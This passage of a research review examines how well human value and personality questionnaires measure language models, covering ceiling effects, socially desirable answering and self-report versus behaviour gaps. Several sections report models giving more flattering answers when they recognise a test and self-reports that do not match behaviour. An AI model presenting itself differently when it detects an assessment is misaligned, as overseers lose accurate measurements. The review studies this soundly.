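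Kirgis also reports that within each provider, larger and more capable models are further from the human average. In most cases they shift towards care, fairness and liberty and away from loyalty and authority. If this is right, it complicates the idea that alignment makes all assistants the same, because models can shift by different amounts and end up further from each other, even when they shift in the same direction.

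The evidence for this is fairly thin. The sample includes only two models each from DeepSeek and xAI, too few to establish a trend within either. A plot of this kind always has a direction of greatest variation, even when the variation is small, so the clusters alone don't show how large the differences are. Kirgis calls the results preliminary and notes that the study can't show which stage of training produced the differences.

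Still, the questionnaire scores from Costa and colleagues give some independent support. Five models appear in both studies: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. The two OpenAI models have the lowest loyalty scores of the five, which matches their lenient ratings of disloyal acts, though this would happen by chance one time in ten. The pattern with size also appears in OpenAI's models. Loyalty falls from 3.65 in GPT-4.1 Nano to 2.57 in Mini and 1.42 in the full GPT-4.1, and authority and purity also fall at each step. GPT-4o scores lower than the smaller GPT-4o Mini on all three. But size alone doesn't account for the differences, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores higher than the smaller Flash Lite on all three foundations.

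Kirgis cites earlier work by Nunes and colleagues, who gave models both the questionnaire and the vignettes and found significant inconsistencies between the two sets of answers. So a difference that appears only on the vignettes doesn't prove that a ceiling effect hid it on the questionnaire, since the two instruments may measure different things.

### Schwartz's values

Rozen and colleagues made the most detailed comparison between models and people on the Portrait Values Questionnaire, though it is also one of the older ones. They tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models, all from 2023 and 2024. They used five prompts, one with the plain instructions and four that told the model to answer as somebody. The "Names" prompt gave a title and surname. The "Value Anchor" prompt described a person with a particular priority, such as obeying all rules and laws, which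 changed from run to run.

They published scores for individual values only for these last two prompts, and only after centring. The table shows some of these scores at temperature zero. The final column, calculated from their results, gives the rank correlation between the six models' order under one prompt and their order under the other.

| Value | People | Six models, Names | Six models, Value Anchor | Rank correlation between prompts |
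|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism (tolerance) | 0.37 | 0.66 to 1.63 | 0.90 to 1.93 | 0.26 |
| Benevolence (caring) | 0.79 | 0.62 to 1.90 | 0.74 to 1.57 | 0.49 |
| Security (personal) | 0.28 | −0.75 to 0.84 | −0.87 to 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Hedonism | 0.23 | −1.38 to 0.50 | −0.61 to 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Conformity (rules) | −0.26 | −1.18 to 0.84 | −0.95 to 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Power (dominance) | −1.40 | −2.98 to −2.39 | −2.30 to −1.72 | 0.49 |

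All six models rate tolerance higher and dominance lower than people do, under both prompts. Their ratings are most similar for dominance. Some rate following rules above their average across values, and others rate it below. Under the Names prompt, the two models furthest apart on following rules are both from Google, Gemini Pro and Gemma 2 9B.

With only six models, a rank correlation below about 0.89 could easily be chance. Personal security is the only value in the table whose correlation reaches that level, with Llama 3.1 8B at the top and Gemini Pro at the bottom under both prompts. This is a demanding test because the two prompts ask the model to be quite different people, but it shows that the other orderings may depend on the prompt as much as on the model.

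Temperature can also affect the results. Under the Names prompt, Gemini Pro ranked caring third of 19 values at temperature 0 and thirteenth at 0.7. Its centred score for caring fell from 1.56 to −0.10, while none of the other five models' scores moved by more than 0.20. Because only one model changed this much, the result could be a data error. If the change is real, a ranking of models on benevolence could depend on a setting that many users never see.

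Rozen and colleagues mapped the 19 values so that those with correlated scores lay close together, and compared the map with the human one. The plain instructions gave the worst match of all the prompts. For Gemini Pro at temperature zero, the mismatch was 0.87 with the plain instructions and 0.11 with the Value Anchor. They concluded that with plain instructions a model tends either to repeat itself almost exactly or to answer questions about the same value inconsistently. In their view, models can't be treated as individuals with one coherent set of priorities. Their good matches with human data therefore show what a model produces when told who to be, and are weaker evidence of an assistant's default profile.

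The centred scores still show some ceilings, although the raw scores are not reported. Centring leaves the gap between a model's highest and lowest values unchanged, and the raw scale runs only from 1 to 6. Under the Names prompt at temperature zero, Gemini Pro's highest value (universal concern for others) and its lowest (power over resources) are 4.77 points apart. Before centring, the first must therefore have averaged at least 5.77 and the second at most 1.23. For Gemma 2 9B, the gap is 4.52 points, so its highest value averaged at least 5.52 and its lowest, dominance, at most 1.48.

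Under the same prompt, GPT-4 instead has six values tied for its highest centred score, 0.66. These are both kinds of benevolence, both kinds of self-direction, and two of the three kinds of universalism. A ceiling would produce this tie, but GPT-4 could also have answered 5 to all of these items, because its top and bottom values are only 3.48 points apart. Dominance, its lowest value, would be at about 2.5 if the six values were at 6, or about 1.5 if they were at 5.

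Newer models show a similar mixture in Song and colleagues' benevolence scores, three of which are above 5.5 and five at 5.00 or below. Whether scores reach the ceiling on this questionnaire seems to depend on the model and the prompt, and benevolence scores below the ceiling can differ a good deal.

### The 106-model study

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 23 closed and 83 open models, including recent ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They conclude that advanced models converge on a narrow, idealised core of values outside the range found among human groups.

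The study used 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey about religion, politics, economics and society, instead of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. It placed each question in 625 backgrounds, which combined four kinds of situational pressure at five levels each, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model. It then converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values and compared them with the answers of about 95,000 people.

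The conversion is the weak point. Five language models voted on which values each question involves. For a question about how important friends are in one's life, all five chose stimulation and conformity, and it is hard to explain why benevolence, the obvious choice, is missing. The human results also look odd, because power ranks second in the average human profile, whereas both kinds of power rank last in the human data that Rozen and colleagues used.

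The models' profiles also contradict the questionnaire results. In Zhang and colleagues' lists of the top three values of 22 models, stimulation ranks first for half the models and benevolence for none. In Rozen and colleagues' results, stimulation scored below every model's own average under both prompts at temperature zero. The two studies use the same value names but probably don't measure the same things, so Zhang and colleagues' larger study can't confirm or refute a ceiling on the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

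Its evidence for convergence is also weaker than its conclusion suggests. Part of the evidence is a two-dimensional map on which the closed models form tight clusters. But the mapping method, UMAP, is designed to keep close neighbours together and does not preserve distances across the whole map. Another part is that 11 of 21 models varied less across backgrounds than people within any one country do. That shows each of these models is consistent, but consistent models can still have quite different values from one another.

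The study's distances suggest that some models differ from each other more than people do on average. Across all ten values, Doubao 1.5 is 0.536 from the human average and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505 from it, so the two models must be at least 0.969 apart. That is well above 0.527, the average distance between people that Zhang and colleagues report. Models at similar distances from the human average, such as GPT-5 (0.974) and Kimi K2 (0.945), could have almost the same profile or differ from that average in opposite directions.

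Like Kirgis, the study does find that more capable models tend to be further from people. The 12 closed models it lists average about 0.95 from the human mean, and the 10 open ones about 0.75. The closed models vary, though, and the paper doesn't report individual value scores or their spread across models, so readers can't see where the models agree.

### A verdict for each scale

Some scales hit a ceiling, but others separate the models fairly well, at least under one wording. The claim that fixed value tests give indistinguishable results is therefore too broad for these results.

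| Scale | Verdict | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness (questionnaire) | A true ceiling for at least five of 14 models. The others are lower, partly because some answer 4 where others answer 5. | Scores under other wordings |
| Care (questionnaire) | A true ceiling on most items for at least four of 14 models. Differences among these four rest on one item or none. | Scores for single items |
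| Loyalty (questionnaire) | Real differences, with no ceiling. The vignettes point the same way for the OpenAI models. | Scores under other wordings |
| Authority (questionnaire) | Real but smaller differences, with no ceiling. | Scores under other wordings |
| Purity (questionnaire) | The widest differences, with a probable floor for at least one model. | Scores for single items |
| Benevolence and universalism | A shared high ranking. Some models reach the ceiling and others stay well below it. | Raw scores and spread for current closed models |
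| Power | A shared low ranking, close to the floor for some models. | Raw scores for single items |
| Personal security | Probably real differences, since the models kept their order under two prompts. | A test with more and newer models |
| Conformity to rules and hedonism | Wide differences, but the order of the models may depend on the prompt. | Repeats with several plain wordings |
| Tradition | A shared low ranking, close to where people put it. Centred scores are lower than people's for five of the six models under each prompt. | Raw scores |
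| Achievement and stimulation | Fairly similar scores near the middle of the profile, with no sign of a ceiling. | Variation across wordings |

The conclusions about moral foundations are better supported than those about Schwartz's values. They rest on raw scores from more recent models that were not assigned an identity, although the wording was never varied. Most of the evidence on Schwartz's values comes from six older models that were told to answer using another person's name or priorities.

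## Why models give socially desirable answers

Many assistants rate care, fairness and benevolence near the top of the scale and power near the bottom. This pattern has three main explanations, and a top score means something different under each.

One explanation is self-presentation, in which the model gives more flattering answers about itself when something in the prompt identifies it as a test. This can happen without any wish to impress anybody, if flattering answers are more probable in text that looks like an assessment.

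The model may also give the answer that people approve of in its training text. Advice columnists, novelists and textbook writers generally approve of people who help others, and they rarely praise people for wanting expensive things. A model that learned this could choose "Very much like me" for a helpful person without identifying the questionnaire, and its answer would be weak evidence of how it treats its users.

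Or the answers may simply be true. Post-training may have given the model a kind and careful character, which its ratings describe accurately.

| Explanation | What should make answers more desirable | How ratings should relate to behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Self-presentation | Signs of a test, such as a label or many items at once | The model behaves less kindly than its ratings suggest |
| Learned right answer | Any item with an obviously approved answer, even alone and without a label | No close link to how this particular model behaves |
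| Accurate report | Nothing about the questionnaire, so answers should stay the same | Ratings fit the model's own behaviour better than another model's |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A model might have a kind character and still rate itself half a point higher when the prompt mentions a test.

### Big Five items in batches

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that much of the later work cites. The experiment measured personality rather than values, using a questionnaire on the Big Five, the broad traits that psychologists use to describe how people differ. Most people would like to score high on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and low on neuroticism (the tendency to worry and feel distressed), so a shift towards desirable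 answers is easy to spot.

The questionnaire has 100 items, each rated from 1 to 5. Salecha and colleagues sent the items in batches of different sizes and started a new conversation for each batch, so the model couldn't see items from earlier batches. A respondent with fixed traits should get the same scores whatever the batch size, but GPT-4's scores changed a great deal.

| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Shift, in standard deviations among people |
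|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five traits moved in the desirable direction. GPT-4's agreeableness score was 1.36 points below the maximum with single items and 0.59 below it with batches of 20, which left less room for further increases. All eight models shifted, and the average shift between one and ten items per prompt ranged from 0.18 human standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4.

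Two further tests link the shift to models recognising the questionnaire. In the first, the researchers showed models some of the items and asked where the items came from. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, PaLM 2 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%. In the second, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey. Its answers then moved towards the desirable end even when the prompt contained only one item. Telling it about the survey had about the same effect as showing it five items at once.

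Salecha and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 was just agreeing with more statements. They reworded every item in the negative, so that agreeing lowered the trait score. The shift toward desirable answers shrank from 1.22 human standard deviations to 0.54 but didn't reverse. Extra agreement would have made the scores on four of the five traits less desirable, so agreement can't be the whole explanation. Reordering the items, paraphrasing them, and varying the temperature from 0 to 1.2 all made little difference. The paraphrasing result suggests that a model doesn't need to have memorised the exact wording to give desirable answers.

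However, recognition is only fairly loosely linked to the size of the shift. Claude 3 was among the models that recognised the survey most reliably, yet its smaller version, Haiku, shifted by only 0.29 standard deviations, less than PaLM 2 or GPT-3.5. Recognition may be necessary for a large shift, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

The experiment also doesn't show which set of answers is distorted. When GPT-4 was given one item at a time, four of its five scores were within about 0.3 points of the midpoint. These may be the model's honest answers. But it might also choose the middle option because nothing in the prompt favours another, and a larger batch might bring out the character it normally shows to users. In that case, the answers from the batch of 20 would describe the model better.

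The researchers are unsure of the cause. In Stanford HAI's interview *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt suggests that models saw this behaviour in their training data and that reinforcement learning from human feedback then implicitly encouraged it. Aadesh Salecha says it is hard to trace to one phase of training. Eichstaedt's suggestion makes the first two explanations harder to separate. People flatter themselves on personality surveys, so a model trained on human text could reproduce flattering answers whenever a prompt looks like such a survey.

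### Other effects of showing items together

Labelling a single item is useful because it gives the model information about the questionnaire without changing the number of items in the prompt. Results are harder to interpret without that condition, as in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026). O'Malley had four OpenAI models answer questionnaires on anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle as a random member of the public, with the items either in separate prompts or all together. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were more socially desirable when the items appeared together. For example, GPT-4o mini's average depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27.

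O'Malley points out that the longer prompt could have worked in other ways, such as by encouraging a more clinical tone, so this result is weaker support for self-presentation than it looks. The complete questionnaire may also have simply helped the models imitate an ordinary respondent, since all 14 desirable shifts moved the model closer to the published population average. For example, the average depression score in the general population is about 3, and GPT-4o mini's lower score was closer to that than its higher one.

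That account fits GPT-4's personality scores less well. Salecha describes the answers before the shift as those of an average person, and the shift moved them towards the 90th percentile for extraversion. Greater realism would not produce such an unusually outgoing, conscientious and calm respondent.

The desirable answers in that case also can't have been accurate reports of the assistant's own anxiety or drinking, because O'Malley instructed the models to describe an imaginary person.

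Models can score at the ceiling of a value questionnaire even when they see its items one at a time. Two Qwen3 models rated all four benevolence items 6 under this condition. However, their prompts included the questionnaire's usual instruction to say how much each person is like you, which may have labeled the items as part of a questionnaire.

### What an item reveals about its purpose

A model could also identify a test from the wording of a single item. To measure how much the wording reveals, Song and colleagues paired each item with the definition of a value or trait and asked the model to answer yes or no to whether the item measures it. They scored the answers with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the proportion of the model's yes answers that were right with the proportion of correct pairs it found.

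Seven models identified the constructs in questionnaire items much better than in everyday replies. Their average F1 was 0.69 for the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, 0.72 for its 21-item version, and 0.83 and 0.80 for two versions of the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire. It was only 0.09 for the everyday replies, which came from Value Portrait, a collection of real user queries with ready-made replies that Song and colleagues also use for their generation-probability scores. A model that answered yes to every pair would score about 0.18 on the 40-item questionnaire and 0.12 on the replies, so the models did no better than guessing on the replies.

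The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference in wording, because the question about the replies was whether they "primarily" measured the construct, which is a stricter test. Also, a reply counts as expressing a value if people who scored high on that value tended to find the reply similar to their own thinking. Such a link can be real without being visible in the text, and Song and colleagues have no data on whether people could spot it. But a separate check without a chatbot gave a similar result. A program that compares sentence meanings matched 77% to 81% of questionnaire items to the right definition, but only 11% to 26% of the replies.

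Recognising a value doesn't determine how a model will rate it. Achievement was the easiest value to identify in the 40-item questionnaire, with an average F1 of 0.93, yet the models' achievement scores range from 1.38 to 6.00. People disagree about whether it is admirable to want others to be impressed by your success. To give a socially desirable answer, a model needs to be able to tell which answer looks good, and this is clearer for an item on helping friends than for one on success.

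### Removing the cues

If models answer according to the construct they recognise, their ratings should be less consistent when the construct is harder to see. Song and colleagues measured this consistency with eta-squared, the share of the variation in one model's item ratings that is explained by which construct each item measures. With $\bar{x}_i$ for the rating of item $i$, $s_v$ for the average over the $n_v$ items that measure value $v$, and $m$ for the average over all items,

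$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_v n_v (s_v - m)^2}{\sum_i (\bar{x}_i - m)^2} .$$

Suppose a questionnaire has two items for benevolence and two for power. If a model rates both benevolence items 6 and both power items 1, eta-squared is 1, because the construct explains all the variation. If it rates one item of each pair 6 and the other 1, eta-squared is 0. Even if items were assigned to constructs at random, the expected eta-squared would be $(K-1)/(N-1)$ for $K$ constructs and $N$ items, which is 0.231 for the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and 0.093 for the 44-item Big Five Inventory.

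Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of these two questionnaires, replacing general statements with concrete behaviour. The original benevolence item says "It's very important to them to help the people around them." In the new version, the person is the first one a friend calls when moving flat or stranded at an airport, and "They keep an eye on how the people in their circle are holding up." The item on being rich now describes a bank balance that grows every year and a house, car and watch that most people could never afford.

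| Average over eight models | Big Five Inventory | Portrait Values Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of constructs (F1), original → rewritten | 0.85 → 0.68 | 0.70 → 0.63 |
| Eta-squared, original → rewritten | 0.492 → 0.241 | 0.526 → 0.432 |
| Eta-squared expected by chance | 0.093 | 0.231 |
| Models in which eta-squared fell | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| p-value for the average fall | .004 | .078 |

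On the personality questionnaire, the rewriting removed nearly two thirds of the consistency above chance (p = .004, the lowest value this test can give with eight models). On the value questionnaire, it removed about one third. Eta-squared rose there in three models, including both Qwen3 models, and its average fall was not statistically significant at the .05 level.

The weaker result for values is little evidence against the role of cues, because the rewriting barely hid the cues. It's difficult to describe a benevolent person without describing benevolence, so the models still recognized the value in most of the rewritten items, and recognition fell by only 0.07.

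Eta-squared also doesn't measure whether the answers are desirable. A model that rated power 6 and benevolence 1 throughout would score as high as one that did the reverse. A fall in eta-squared therefore shows that the ratings within a value became less alike. This could happen because the new items add details that have little to do with the value, such as airports and watches, and the ratings vary with those details. Giving both versions to people would show how much of the fall to expect from the added details alone.

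The order of the values changed little when the items were rewritten. The models' profiles on the original and rewritten items correlate at 0.72 on average, close to the 0.74 between the original 40-item and 21-item versions. If the profiles depended mainly on obvious wording, they should have changed more. Either the rewritten items still contained enough cues for the models to recognise what was being measured, or something other than recognition keeps the order stable.

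An item's content may itself prompt a socially desirable answer. Even a reader who has never heard of benevolence as a psychological construct can tell that someone whose friends can always call when they're stranded is a good friend. So an item can give fewer clues about the construct it measures and still have an obviously approved answer.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) supports this possibility. The study used vignettes that vary several facts about a person at once, such as religion, job and country of origin. Researchers use this format with people because it partly disguises the study's topic, which reduces socially desirable answers. When asked how close they could imagine being to the person described, German participants gave lower ratings to Muslims and people from mainly Muslim countries. Some models did the opposite, rating people from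 Syria higher than people from Poland or Ukraine.

Weeber and colleagues found socially desirable answers particularly in instruction-tuned models, although negative biases towards marginalised groups persisted in less explicit tasks. They suggest that mentioning such a group is enough to trigger an answer learned in post-training. If they are right, disguising a test won't remove desirable answers as long as its content still suggests which answer is approved. However, the study didn't measure values, and the models may have recognised the vignettes as a test of bias anyway.

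### Memorised items and scoring rules

Value questionnaires are easy to find online, often with their scoring instructions, so models may have learned them in training. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this with 21 models and four questionnaires, including the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and the first version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

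| Task, averaged over 21 models | Portrait Values | Moral Foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying a hidden keyword from an item | 59% correct | 38% correct |
| Matching an item to its value or foundation | F1 of 0.92 | F1 of 0.95 |
| Stating how many points each answer earns | Off by 0.12 points | Off by 0.62 points |
| Choosing the answer that earns a requested score | Off by 0.35 points | Off by 0.70 points |

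The models could rarely recite the items. When given only the questionnaire's name and an item's number, they produced text that differed from the real item, on average, by more than the item's own length. This was partly because they paraphrased items or refused to reproduce them for copyright reasons. GPT-5 supplied 85% of the keywords for the Portrait Values Questionnaire and 88% for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, far more than the average model.

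Han and colleagues conclude that the Portrait Values Questionnaire is strongly contaminated. Some of their tasks, however, can be solved by reading carefully. The item on being rich also mentions having "a lot of money", so a model can guess a hidden "rich" without having seen the item before. Matching items to values takes understanding more than memory, as the rewritten items show: no model could have memorised them in advance, and recognition was still 0.63. (The F1 of 0.92 is higher than Song and colleagues' 0.69 partly because here the models could pick one value from a list.)

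The scoring of the Portrait Values Questionnaire is also easy to work out, since "Very much like me" always earns the most points. The larger errors on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire may have occurred partly because the prompt described all scores as positive integers, while the official scale starts at 0.

The last task shows that models can produce a chosen score on request. Self-presentation requires this ability, but a model that has it may not use it unprompted. So the study makes the first two explanations more plausible without showing that either is correct. If a model's training data included both the questionnaire and articles reporting that most people value benevolence highly, the model could repeat that finding as its own profile.

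### Style or substance in people

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before language models. Values are desirable goals by definition, so a value questionnaire can never be free of desirability. If people who tend to give good-looking answers also rate benevolence highly, they may be exaggerating, or they may really value benevolence more because they care more than others about getting on with people. Psychologists call the first explanation style and the second substance.

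In *Value priorities and social desirability* (1997), Schwartz and colleagues tested whether socially desirable responding is a matter of style or substance. They gave a value survey and a standard social desirability scale to 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish students of social work. If it is style, people with high desirability scores should rate all values as more important and copy the priorities of the people around them. If it is substance, they should give more weight to values that support social harmony (conformity, security, benevolence and tradition) and less to values that can disturb it (hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, achievement and power).

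Both samples supported the substantive predictions. They gave weak evidence that people with high desirability scores rated values higher in general, and no evidence that these people copied the values of those around them. Correcting people's value scores for desirability therefore risks removing real differences in what they care about.

This result can't simply be applied to models, but parts of the method can. Testing for general inflation requires a model's average over all items and a separate measure of how strongly that model shifts towards desirable answers. Song and colleagues published scores that give the average, and Salecha and colleagues published measures of the shift, but for different models. A researcher could collect both for a few dozen models quite cheaply.

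Testing whether models copy their surroundings is harder, because it's unclear what a model's surroundings are. They could be the average person in the training text, the speakers of the language in the prompt, or the other assistants that people write about online. Models' value rankings often resemble the average human ranking, but copying any of the three could produce that resemblance.

The prediction about which values rise and fall together seems the most useful for models. A researcher could give the Portrait Values Questionnaire with and without a label and see which ratings change. If conformity, tradition and security rose along with benevolence, the models would resemble people who score high on social desirability. If benevolence and universalism rose but tradition did not change, the models' ratings would reflect a different idea of a good answer, perhaps one specific to assistants.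 Universalism would be interesting because the 1997 study made no prediction for it.

On the personality questionnaire, GPT-4's openness score rose by 0.77 points, as much as its agreeableness score. Among Schwartz's values, openness is closest to self-direction and stimulation. Under the 1997 study's hypothesis, these values should be lower in people with high desirability scores. GPT-4 may therefore have been using a different standard from those people, although comparing two kinds of questionnaire gives only weak evidence.

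Style and substance can also occur together. *Substance and style in socially desirable responding* reports on two groups of army officer trainees, 57 and 62 people, who completed desirability scales when they applied and again three years later. They generally scored higher as applicants, when they had a reason to look good, but those who scored high relative to the others the first time also tended to do so the second time.

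Researchers could use the same design with assistants, testing a group of models with and without signs that they are being tested, to see how much the scores rise and whether the models' ranking changes. Even if the ranking stayed the same, the models might differ only in how much they inflate their self-ratings, so researchers would still need to compare the ratings with the models' behaviour to see whether they are accurate.

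### How well models describe themselves

If the ratings are accurate, a model that rates itself as more helpful should behave more helpfully. Researchers have mostly tested this with personality and behaviour specific to assistants, and have found that self-ratings match behaviour poorly.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces 300 items about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. This avoids the objection that human questionnaires contain items that don't apply to models. The items formed five scales. When 151 people rated 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour, the average correlation between self-report and those ratings was only .09. After correction for unreliable human ratings, the correlation was still near zero on four scales but was .40 on verbosity,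 so the models' self-reports seem to match their behaviour somewhat on that trait.

Other studies also find that models' self-reported traits often don't match their behaviour. *The Personality Illusion (2025)* finds that self-reported personality agrees with behaviour in tasks at close to chance level in small and medium models, and only sporadically in the largest. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs (2026)* compares a model's rating of a statement with its behaviour in situations built from that statement. For several traits, higher ratings went with behaviour that showed less of the trait.

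Weak correlations between self-reports and behaviour can also occur when the ratings are honest, for example if they barely vary between models. Broad traits also predict specific acts poorly in people, which is one reason *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs (2026)* asks whether the models or the questionnaires are at fault. It also warns that a model that has just called itself cautious may act cautiously because the statement is still in its prompt. Agreement is better evidence of a stable character if the self-report and the behaviour come from separate conversations.

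Unlike the other studies, *Strangers to Themselves (2026)* tests whether a model's statements about itself fit its own behaviour better than they fit the behaviour of other models. The fit to its own behaviour was better by only 0.02. A model's answers about capable AI agents in general predicted its behaviour about as well as its answers about itself (0.28 against 0.24). Large models from three developers were better at predicting how assistants behave, but not at identifying what was particular to themselves.

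A model's answers may instead describe correctly how assistants tend to behave but reveal little about its own peculiarities. If all models give this general description, their profiles will be nearly uniform even where their behaviour differs, and in some areas it differs a lot. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the share of reliably measurable variation that is specific to one model ranges from about 0.04 for ability on academic subjects to about 0.97 for choices the models make as agents.

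### Which explanations remain

The evidence is strongest against explaining the results by a tendency to agree with statements or by exact memory of the items. A tendency to agree can't explain why GPT-4's neuroticism score fell or why its shift persisted when items were worded negatively. Exact memory isn't necessary, since paraphrased personality items produced the same shift and models recognised values in newly written items.

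The third explanation, in its original form, also looks doubtful. There is little sign that models can accurately report how they differ from one another, so a benevolence score of 6 is poor evidence that an assistant is kinder than one that scored 5. The score may still be accurate for assistants as a group, and none of these behavioural studies tested the Portrait Values Questionnaire at its ceiling.

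Self-presentation and the learned right answer are much harder to tell apart. Salecha and colleagues changed GPT-4's answers by adding a label without changing the item, which supports self-presentation. But the learned right answer would predict the same change if the training text contains many flattering answers to labelled surveys. The learned right answer also better fits the effects that Weeber and colleagues found in disguised questions and the Qwen3 models' top ratings for single benevolence items. Neither result rules out self-presentation, since the models may have recognised a test in both cases.

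A more decisive experiment would independently vary whether the model sees signs of a test and whether an item has an obviously approved answer. Half the items would have such an answer, and every item would appear both in a labelled questionnaire and in an ordinary conversation. If desirable answers depended mostly on the label, that would support self-presentation. If they depended mostly on the content, it would be more likely that the model had learned which answer is right, though the experiment would not show whether it learned this from human text or in post-training.

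## Base models compared with their post-trained versions

A base model and the assistant built from it share the same pre-training, so differences between their answers should come from post-training. Comparing them could show where socially desirable answers come from, and whether assistants with near-uniform profiles were less alike before post-training. However, it is difficult to get a base model to fill in a questionnaire.

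### Getting a rating from a base model

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked 15 base models and 20 post-trained ones to rate ready-made replies to thousands of described situations. The models had to choose one of the six answers from the Portrait Values Questionnaire and write nothing else. Fourteen of the base models gave a valid answer less than 1% of the time, and the other, Granite 3.3, gave one about a third of the time. Thirteen of the post-trained models gave one at least 97% of the time.

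Four base models from the Qwen family almost never produced a valid rating, but they gave valid answers nearly every time when they had to pick one of two replies. Their failures are about format and are not evidence that base models lack values. Some post-trained models, such as Phi-3 Medium, also failed almost completely at the ratings. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore treat invalid answers as missing rather than neutral.

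Researchers can avoid the problem by reading the model's probabilities. They end the prompt where the answer would begin and record how probable the model finds each of the six options as the next token. If $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$, rescaled so that the six add up to 1, a natural score for the item is the average rating weighted by these probabilities:

$$\bar{x} = \sum_{k=1}^{6} k\,p_k .$$

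Rescaling the probabilities of the answer options to sum to 1 always produces a score, even for a model that would hardly ever have continued the text with a rating. If the six options together have a probability of 0.02, rescaling raises the total to 1, and the score looks as reliable as any other. It would help if researchers also published the total before rescaling.

### When more confidence looks like a change in values

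Suppose a base model puts half its probability on 6 and spreads the other half evenly over the six options, from 1 to 6. Its expected score is $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 3.5 = 4.75$. A post-trained model that is certain of 6 scores 6. Since 6 is the most likely answer for both models, the 1.25-point increase reflects greater confidence rather than a changed preference.

More generally, if a model puts a share $c$ of its probability on its favourite answer $k$ and spreads the rest evenly, its score is

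$$\bar{x} = c\,k + (1 - c) \times 3.5 .$$

As confidence grows, every score moves away from 3.5, the middle of the scale. In the example, the score on a power item for which 1 is both models' most likely answer would fall from 2.25 to 1. Post-training that only made a model more confident would therefore raise benevolence scores and lower power scores, as one would also expect training in kindness to do.

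A bias towards a particular position has a similar effect. A base model might put half its probability on "Very much like me" and half on whichever option comes first. It would score 6 when the list starts with "Very much like me" and 3.5 when the list starts with "Not like me at all", which again averages to 4.75. Averaging over orders, the usual remedy, stops the bias from favouring either end of the scale, but the score still shrinks towards the middle. The scores for the two orders are worth reporting separately, because a model that is unsure but has no position bias would score 4.75 in both.

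Such biases were common in earlier models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that 43 models tended to choose the option labelled "A". After the researchers adjusted for the order and labels of the options, the answers were close to uniformly random. *GYROval* also cites a test by Zheng and colleagues in which LLaMA-30B, a base model, chose A for 34.6% of 1,000 balanced multiple-choice questions and D for 15.8%. If a base model's answers to a value questionnaire were random after such an adjustment, it would score about 3.5 on every value, and comparing it with the assistant would show only the assistant's profile.

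To check how much confidence contributes to the gap between the two models' scores, a researcher could sharpen the base model's probabilities. Squaring the six probabilities in the first example and rescaling them raises the score from 4.75 to 5.72 without changing how the options rank by probability. If sharpening the base model until it is as certain as the assistant closes most of the gap, a change in values can explain only the small remainder.

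### Four matched pairs

Song and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B. They scored each version from its next-token probabilities over numbered options and averaged the scores across the two option orders. Both versions received the same plain prompt, without the chat template (the formatting that marks a user's message for an assistant).

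Testing both models the same way makes the comparison fair, but it also means the assistant isn't tested in its normal setting. To check how much this matters, Song and colleagues compared each assistant's value profile from probabilities with the one from its written answers. The two correlated at 0.98 for Gemma3-27B, 0.88 for Gemma3-4B and 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.54 for Qwen3-30B. The comparison between Qwen3-30B and its base model may therefore not describe the assistant as people use it.

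The table shows how much each score changed from the base model to the post-trained one. Agreeableness comes from the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which uses a five-point scale. The last column is the rank correlation between the ten values before and after post-training.

| Pair | Benevolence | Universalism | Agreeableness | Order of values, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.003 | −0.09 | +0.24 | 0.87 |
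| Gemma3-4B | +2.22 | +2.14 | +0.76 | 0.15 |
| Gemma3-27B | +1.06 | +0.83 | +0.90 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B | +1.05 | +1.06 | +0.34 | 0.85 |

Eleven of the 12 scores rose, and the average change across all 12 was 0.88 points. The pairs differ so much that this average describes none of them well. One score rose by only 0.003 points, and Qwen2.5-7B's two value scores hardly moved. Without Gemma3-4B, the average falls to 0.60 points.

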